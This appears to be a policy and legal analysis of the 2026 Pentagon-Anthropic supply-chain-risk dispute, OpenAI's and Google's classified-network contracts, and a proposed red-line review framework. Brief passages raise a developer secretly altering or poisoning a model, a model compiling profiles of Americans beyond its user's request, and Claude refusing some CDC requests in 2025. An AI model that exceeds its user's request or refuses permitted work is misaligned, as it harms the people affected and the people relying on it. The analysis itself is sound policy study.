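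Michael had the opposite complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could go beyond a red line if it called the company in real time and got permission. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations other than through its usage policy. Still, both sides had reason to care about who could grant exceptions, because that party holds the residual control right over the red line, whatever the main clause contains.

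Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers and would never let any of them hold a veto over his department. He said that unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that the government needed Claude.

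Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reportedly completed a deal for classified networks the same day.

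### The two arguments

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people in charge of the military, and Congress passes the laws that bind them all. Hegseth contrasted these people with "unelected tech executives". On this view, an all-lawful-uses clause already contains the limits that elected government has chosen, and a supplier that adds more is making policy without a mandate. If several suppliers did the same, the rules of an operation could depend on whose software a unit was running.

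Another practical argument is that nobody can list every situation in which a red line would do harm. Suppose hundreds of drones attack a ship faster than its crew can respond. A strict ban on autonomous weapons might forbid the only effective defence, and the crew would have no time to consult Anthropic. The Pentagon would prefer to leave such cases to its commanders, who are accountable for the result.

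The third argument concerns trust. Anthropic trains each version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot fully understand the resulting model. The government's lawyers argued that, whatever the contract allowed, the company could secretly change a model "in advance" to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

Anthropic accepted much of the argument about authority. Amodei wrote in his public statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that the restriction on surveillance should stay because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that "existing law was not written to address".

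For example, suppose officials may lawfully read public posts and buy commercial records of where phones have been. Human analysts might do this for a few hundred suspects, because the work is slow and expensive. With a capable model, officials might compile a file on every adult in the country, and each step would still be lawful. The time and expense had protected people from surveillance that no statute prohibited. A contract for all lawful uses would then allow something that no legislature had considered. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

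Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. He told Michael that his proposals came from knowing the "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" of Anthropic's own models, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

A supplier has good reason to warn that its product will fail, since it usually knows most about how. But the warning can become outdated. A better model might pass tests that Claude would have failed in 2026, so the two sides could in principle have agreed on a test and a date to review the restriction. No test would settle the question of surveillance, and knowing how to train a model gives a company no special authority over how much the state should know about its citizens. Congress is the proper body to fill a gap in the law, but it may take years, and until it acts,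 the gap benefits the same executive branch that wants the clause. Anthropic's position is easier to defend if the company is refusing to take part than if it is claiming the right to set the rules.

Both sides agreed that they could end their relationship. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the work. The lawsuits were about the measures the government took in addition to ending the relationship.

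### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic filed a separate case over each on 9 March. The case in the appeals court in Washington concerned section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, and the case in California concerned section 3252 of title 10, according to Anthropic's opening brief in the Washington case (Anthropic, 2026). Neither statute was the usual way to drop a supplier. Notice & Comment, a law blog, described section 4713 as rarely used and contrasted it with ordinary procurement channels.

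Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 to address the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by inserting a malicious function. The Pentagon made its whole case that Anthropic posed such a risk in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

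The government later dropped that claim, since Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before approving it and decides when to deploy it. Many other vendors could also try to hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms.

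The government also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting sabotage.

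Lin blocked the measures provisionally on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. He had not explained to Congress why milder measures would not be enough. The regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

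Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. In the earlier hearings, the Justice Department had described a much narrower ban than the one in his post. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that the department told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a Pentagon security system.

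In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the matter. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

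On 25 September, those two judges upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that this statute does not require a bad motive. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude.

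Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had given up its claim about deployed models in this case too. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved the problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think Congress had let the government blacklist a company for the "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

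The two rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes. They differ more on the significance of a developer's control over how its model is trained. Lin thought that any supplier has this kind of control and that testing was the remedy. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it a danger in itself once the two sides had fallen out over the contract.

The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. Frontier developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety stack and monitored cloud servers give it more technical control over its Pentagon model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon trusts OpenAI more, but a future disagreement could end that trust.

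In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it.

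### What a refusal can cost

If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

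A company that weighed only revenue would have given up the two red lines. Anthropic told the court that doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it evidently valued them for other reasons. Other developers may value such terms less. Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly reached follow-up agreements for classified networks, but it is hard to tell whether the government's treatment of Anthropic influenced them. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised these concerns, they may have had no objections for the government to overcome.

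Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, warned the D.C. Circuit about the effect on future negotiations. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best.

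This matters for unforeseen risks because the developer will often be the first to notice one. A developer that expects to suffer for an unwelcome warning may soften it or wait until the evidence is overwhelming. The Pentagon paid for risk forecasts in July 2025 to avoid surprises, but it will get less honest forecasts if its suppliers have learned to be careful about what they tell it.

Anthropic had some protection because Lin's first injunction came within a month of the two posts and the government still wanted its technology. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had started to deploy it. A smaller company with a less desirable product might have run out of money or customers before any court could help.

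The California ruling also relied heavily on what officials had said openly. Lin inferred their motive from the posts about Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and from a memo's complaints about the company's dealings with the press. A more careful administration could write a longer memo, finish it before announcing anything and keep quiet on social media. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, it would not even need to hide a motive, because it could cite the restrictions that a company trains into its model as its reason for acting.

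A developer facing such a customer would therefore gain little by wording its red lines more precisely. It might do better to negotiate at the outset how the contract would end, including a notice period, help for the government in switching suppliers, and a promise that the government will not punish the developer for declining a use. Amodei offered help with switching only after the dispute had begun. Even if the contract included the government's promise, a court might not enforce it when officials invoke national security.

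## OpenAI's contract for classified military networks

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. OpenAI said it had kept both red lines Anthropic was defending and added a third, but it also accepted the all-lawful-uses standard that Anthropic had refused. These terms are compatible only if the law or other parts of the arrangement forbid what the red lines forbid. OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March, enough to test part of its claim that it kept the red lines.

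### What the clauses settle

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, with "operational requirements" and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined this wording for the research company Answer.AI in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and found that these added conditions change very little. The military decides its own operational requirements, and it could probably write its own safety protocols too, since none are well established yet. The condition about protocols also does little to address unforeseen risks, because a danger that has a well-established protocol is already familiar.

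The contract's clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract, the system may not "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause doesn't apply. The word "independently" leaves another gap, since an officer who approves forty targets a minute on a model's advice is arguably still directing the weapons.

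The contract similarly bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities", meaning the same laws and policies. OpenAI gives social credit scoring as an example of what its third red line forbids. But a new kind of automated decision will often appear before any rule that requires a person to approve it.

The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI, in realistic environments before deployment. The directive is the only Pentagon policy given a date in the published text, 25 January 2023, and OpenAI's claim about later changes in the law depends partly on that date.

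For intelligence work, the February text lists the Fourth Amendment (which protects against unreasonable searches), two statutes on intelligence and surveillance, Executive Order 12333 (which governs the intelligence agencies), and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon already had to obey all of these, and some are easier for the government to change than others. Amending the Constitution is close to impossible and changing a statute takes an act of Congress, but a president can rewrite an executive order alone, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

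The February text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". A surveillance programme with almost any constraint might comply. As Axios' *Scoop* pointed out, the words "private information" would also have left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance had concerned this kind of data. Some legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the law on such data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

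After a public backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the text. Under the March wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also states in the text that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought commercially. Of all the published terms, this one most clearly goes further than existing law. Because of that statement, the Pentagon's lawyers would also find it hard to argue later that bought data doesn't count.

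The March wording still has gaps. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could read as making the ban no wider than existing law, although the sentence on bought data makes that reading harder to defend. It also uses the term "U.S. persons", which in American intelligence law includes citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a foreign student on a visa.

The hardest word to apply in the ban on monitoring Americans is "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the model searches purchased phone records and builds profiles of two thousand Americans in the process. The analyst never meant to monitor them. A ban that depends on intent works badly when a model does more than its user asked, and many unforeseen risks will probably arise that way. The parties could have added a duty that depends on the result,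 such as deleting the profiles and reporting the event whenever the system compiles information on more than a certain number of Americans.

### Law at signing or law at the time of use

Much of the published text refers to law and policy, so its value depends on which version of them applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the laws change. On X, a user asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the Pentagon took "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at that time.

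Howard and Versweyveld, who quote her reply, conclude that the published wording does not achieve this. They first argue that contracts normally refer to the law in force when they are carried out. In 1871 a railway settled an injury claim by giving a couple named Mottley free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railway no longer had to honour the Mottleys' passes.

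Their second argument is that a government can't bargain away its power to legislate. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court read a clause about complying with "all applicable statutes" as covering later statutes too. Howard and Versweyveld add that parties who want their contract governed by the law as it stood on a certain date can write a "freezing clause", which appears mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause, and the experts they consulted had never seen one in government procurement.

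The court cases are weaker support than they look, because in each of them a new, stricter law overrode an older promise, while OpenAI is worried about a looser law. If Congress gave the military more freedom to use autonomous weapons, a contract that kept OpenAI's model out of them would not restrict Congress, and the Pentagon could buy another model. Similarly, a car hire firm can forbid its customers to drive above 60 miles an hour even after the government raises the speed limit to 70. Anthropic's red lines restricted lawful uses for about two years without impairing the government's sovereignty. The savings banks in *Winstar* also won their case, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise even though Congress had been free to change the law.

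OpenAI could therefore have obtained a fixed standard, but the published wording is a poor way to do so. "Applicable law" with no date most naturally means the law that applies when the Pentagon acts. Mulligan's reply is evidence of what OpenAI intended, but the user had asked about the Pentagon, which does not appear to have publicly endorsed her reading. OpenAI's best textual argument is the date beside Directive 3000.09. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence containing that date as only describing current policy, but a court might decide that the parties included the date to fix the version. Even then, the dated sentence is about testing. The requirement of human control is in a separate sentence that refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants", as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put it in a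 remark quoted by Howard and Versweyveld.

### A change to Directive 3000.09

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV, reports that in June the policy required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The guidance refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical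 operational decisions.

Suppose the new directive adopts the idea in the April guidance. It would let a model send drones to attack while a person watches and can intervene, and it would let computer simulations replace tests in realistic environments. A base commander then wants OpenAI's model to direct the base's defensive drones. The table shows how the two readings of the contract apply to each change, and adds a stricter directive for comparison.

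| Change to the directive | If the law at the time of use counts | If the law at signing counts |
|---|---|---|
| A person need only monitor the attack | The clause no longer forbids the use, because no policy requires more. | OpenAI can object, but it has to show that the 2023 directive required human control. |
| Simulations may replace realistic tests | The commander can rely on simulations. | The Pentagon must still test the system in realistic environments. |
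| A person must approve every strike | The contract becomes stricter along with the policy. | The contract stays the same, but the commander must still obey the new directive. |

Even if OpenAI established that the 2023 policy applies, it could still lose the argument about the drones. That policy refers to human judgement rather than human control, and it does not specify what level is appropriate. The Pentagon could say that monitoring is appropriate when drones attack faster than a crew can respond. Which version of the policy applies matters more for testing, where the 2023 standard is more definite.

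Tying the contract to the law as it stood at signing protects OpenAI only if the rules later become looser. A better clause would hold the Pentagon to the 2023 directive or the current one, whichever is stricter. But no choice of date helps with a capability that the law did not address in February 2026, because the contract would preserve that gap.

### What OpenAI can do when no clause applies

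OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It argues that its arrangement lets it see and prevent misuse, whereas other developers reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

The most important part of the contract is OpenAI's control of the safety stack. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training, and that it can use classifiers it runs and updates itself to "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. This is a residual control right, which OpenAI can use without first proving a breach. But a classifier may detect what a user asks for without revealing why. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to protesters in Ohio.

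The Pentagon might also object when the safety stack blocks something lawful. On one reading, the contract only permits the Pentagon to use the system for lawful purposes and does not promise that the model will carry out every lawful request, so a refusal would not breach it. The Pentagon could answer that it bought a working system, and that a supplier who blocks lawful work is withholding part of what it sold.

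NSPM-11 strengthens the Pentagon's side of this argument. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contract terms that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. If OpenAI's contract gained such a term, a classifier update that blocked a newly discovered danger might count as degrading the system, and OpenAI would then need federal approval before deploying it.

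Accounts differ on how the memorandum treats companies that resist it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes it as ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. MeriTalk describes a milder rule that lets agencies terminate contracts if a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's aims. Under the stricter version, OpenAI could lose the contract for using the discretion it says it has.

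OpenAI also limits the deployment to the cloud, where it can monitor and update the model, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an "edge device", such as a computer inside a drone, and that its contract does not allow this. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to drones that fly with other software, as long as the connection held. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Such software can influence who gets attacked without being inside a weapon. The Pentagon said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, but that is a Pentagon policy, which running the model in the cloud does not enforce.

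OpenAI's cleared staff might notice what a classifier misses. The company promises that engineers will work alongside the military, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The phrase leaves unclear whether a researcher can pause an operation, see every use or only answer questions. An engineer who sees a worrying use on a classified network also can't describe it to colleagues who lack the right clearance, and those colleagues may include the people who decide what OpenAI does next.

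OpenAI says it could terminate the contract "as with any contract" if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But a lawful use could turn out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected without any breach. OpenAI would then need some other right to leave, and it has not published one. Leaving would directly lose OpenAI little money. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under the agreement, which has a ceiling of $200 million. The treatment of Anthropic suggests, however, that leaving could harm OpenAI much more than the lost revenue would.

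The last device is the exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Because of it, the two sides must negotiate before a particularly sensitive use begins, regardless of what the model can do by then. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, but it is not in the clauses that OpenAI quotes. The company says that serving these agencies would need "a new agreement", while Altman, according to Axios, spoke of "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds like a smaller step.

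The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Poulson found that when OpenAI announced it, the company already had a $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the announcement. But an exclusion that depends on an agency's name offers less protection when two organisations work so closely together.

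### The planned working group

Along with the March wording, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon "plans to convene" a working group of leaders from frontier AI developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expects the group to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue on emerging AI capabilities, privacy, and national security challenges". It would be a standing body that could also discuss unforeseen risks. No charter, list of members or record of a meeting seems to be public, so the group may never have met.

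The most likely members are the companies with agreements for classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft among them, but not Anthropic. If the Pentagon invites only its current suppliers, it will leave out Anthropic, the developer that disagreed with it most, and the suppliers that attend will know what happened to Anthropic. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests a place for independent scientists, civil liberties groups or Congress.

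OpenAI describes the group as advisory. It could not halt a use of a model, order a developer to change one or amend anyone's contract. It could still be useful if a developer that finds a new capability tells the others and the Pentagon before the model reaches a classified network. The July 2025 agreements already allowed the Pentagon and each company to exchange such information separately. A group could compare warnings from several developers, and the Pentagon would find it harder to dismiss a concern that four suppliers shared. For this to work, the Pentagon would at least have to promise to answer the group's recommendations within a set time.

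The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 might apply. It generally covers any group that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, unless every member is a federal employee. The agency must give such a committee a charter, balance the viewpoints of its members, announce its meetings and normally open them to the public. It can close a meeting to discuss classified matters, but the charter and the membership would usually still be public. The act exempts the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Pentagon as a whole.

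With company executives as members, the working group would fit the act's definition if the Pentagon asked it for joint recommendations. However, the General Services Administration's rules under the act exclude meetings where people only give their individual views or exchange information, and "ongoing dialogue" could easily describe such meetings. The Pentagon could therefore avoid the act by never asking the group to agree on anything, but without joint recommendations the group would be no more than a series of separate briefings.

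### What outsiders cannot check

An amendment dated 27 February, among the documents that The Intercept obtained in court, adds a clause under which OpenAI's engineers help government employees set up and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. In the unredacted text, the engineers' job is to make the system work for the military, which is quite different from the safety role that OpenAI emphasised to the public. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely, so outsiders cannot tell whether it provides for OpenAI to oversee the Pentagon or the reverse. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, so OpenAI may have negotiated something that those companies did not.

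The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes another document, a version of the contract labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models" for national security work. The text defined these as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. It said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it, before the two sides signed.

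The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at an unspecified time. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, though it could still have appeared in an earlier version that has since been replaced.

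Some evidence supports The Intercept. It had asked only for final documents, none of those it received was marked as a draft, and a separate document shows that both sides agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February. But that document doesn't prove which text they agreed to, and it is not unusual for an official to release the wrong file. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses. Only the correct document could show which text was agreed. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

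Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer who criticised the July 2025 agreements, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean something milder, since the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help choose targets for an airstrike, and a model for military planners would have to refuse less often even if it still enforced all three red lines. The term would matter more if it obliged OpenAI to give the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses. The Pentagon could then treat a stricter classifier as a failure to deliver, and OpenAI would no longer have full discretion over its safety stack. Both sides now say the contract contains no such obligation, but OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for one.

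It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ever signed the March wording on surveillance. When Axios reported the wording, the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but it did not provide the clauses. The amendment that the government released predates the March wording, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon signed that wording.

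OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over the safety stack is even harder to check, because the phrase comes from the company's own summary, not from a clause it has quoted. The actual term may be in the "System Oversight" section and may have conditions, such as a duty to consult the Pentagon before blocking a use.

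## Google's Pentagon agreement and a proposed company review body

Google signed an agreement for classified military work in late April 2026, two months after OpenAI. On 1 May, the Pentagon named seven companies whose AI it would run on classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

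The War Department said all eight agreements were for "lawful operational use" but didn't list the products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The products matter because the companies had very different amounts of control to give up. Nvidia has released language models as open source, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it without asking Nvidia. Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, discussed what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

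### What Google can refuse

Most of what is known about Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the deal. The site reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source separately confirmed to Axios that the deal allows all lawful uses (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Information also quoted a sentence from the contract that denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

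Google can therefore object to a lawful use, but no reported term lets it block one. It also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety stack. Google seems to have given up the residual control right that OpenAI relies on most. The sentence denying Google a veto doesn't cover unlawful uses, but Google would have to learn of such a use before it could act.

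The contract reportedly says that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who also commented on OpenAI's contract, thinks this wording has no legal weight. In his view, it means such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. OpenAI's March clause instead says "shall not". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

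*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the BBC described the terms more favourably, as limits that extend to target selection. Both accounts could be accurate if the agreement mentions these uses without forbidding them. Judging by the quoted wording, Google obtained a statement of intention rather than a prohibition.

Google may have asked for a stricter test than appropriate oversight. Two weeks before the deal, Host (2026), in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings*, relayed reports that Google had proposed to rule out autonomous weapons without "a human in the loop". But reporters may have been paraphrasing the clause on appropriate oversight. Only the contract would settle this, and the government had not yet produced Google's agreement for classified networks when The Intercept published its documents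 in September. The lack of an oversight section in the Google papers released so far is therefore weak evidence about the current terms.

In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The reviewers knew what the drones were for. A contract that allows any lawful purpose gives reviewers much less to judge, because the customer will choose many of the uses after signing.

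### Turner's proposal

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the spring trying to get binding limits into the deal. He used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. He later published a version for any company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Turner describes what happened to his proposal for a review body in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Over lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the Pentagon agreement before the senior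 staff had given their evaluation. Turner left the company on 9 June, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. These events are given only from Turner's side, and he warns in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that readers cannot verify how he characterises people.

The framework has two red lines, which Turner calls standards. Standard 1 keeps the company's AI out of any system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. The system must also work slowly enough for that judgement to be genuine, so an officer's approval of forty targets a minute would probably not count. The standard exempts automatic defence against missiles and drones already in flight, so a ship under attack by hundreds of drones could use the company's AI. This exemption addresses one of the Pentagon's practical objections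 to Anthropic's red line.

Standard 2 forbids using bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores of people who are not already individual subjects of an investigation. It covers data bought from brokers and data collected by accident while watching someone else. It protects everyone on American soil, including the foreign student whom OpenAI's clause leaves out. Analysing such a person individually would require a judge's order. The rules are looser abroad, particularly in war zones.

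If a government insists on permission for all lawful uses, the company would ask to see the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses, and a neutral auditor would check compliance. The company would allow work that touches either standard only on systems it can monitor and can suspend within 72 hours. For networks with no outside connection, it would license narrow models for jobs such as translation. These licences would expire after a year, so the company could regularly decline to renew them without having to prove a breach.

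### The review body

A seven-member body would check contracts against the two standards. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with government (at Google, the Cloud business). The last would come from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of armed conflict. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances, and at least four full-time staff would support the body.

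The body would be advisory, except that nobody could remove or weaken the monitoring and suspension tools without its approval. On other matters, the chief scientist or chief executive could override it, but all the company's AI employees would receive an annual report showing how often this had happened.

| Rule | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud staff hold two of the seven seats | Researchers misjudging how military contracts work | Two votes may lean towards the sale. |
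| Members recuse themselves from their own team's deals | Sellers judging their own sale | The body loses the people who know the deal best. |
| Reviews take ten business days, with one extension of up to ten more | Endless delay that loses the customer | If the body misses the deadline, the contract can go ahead. |
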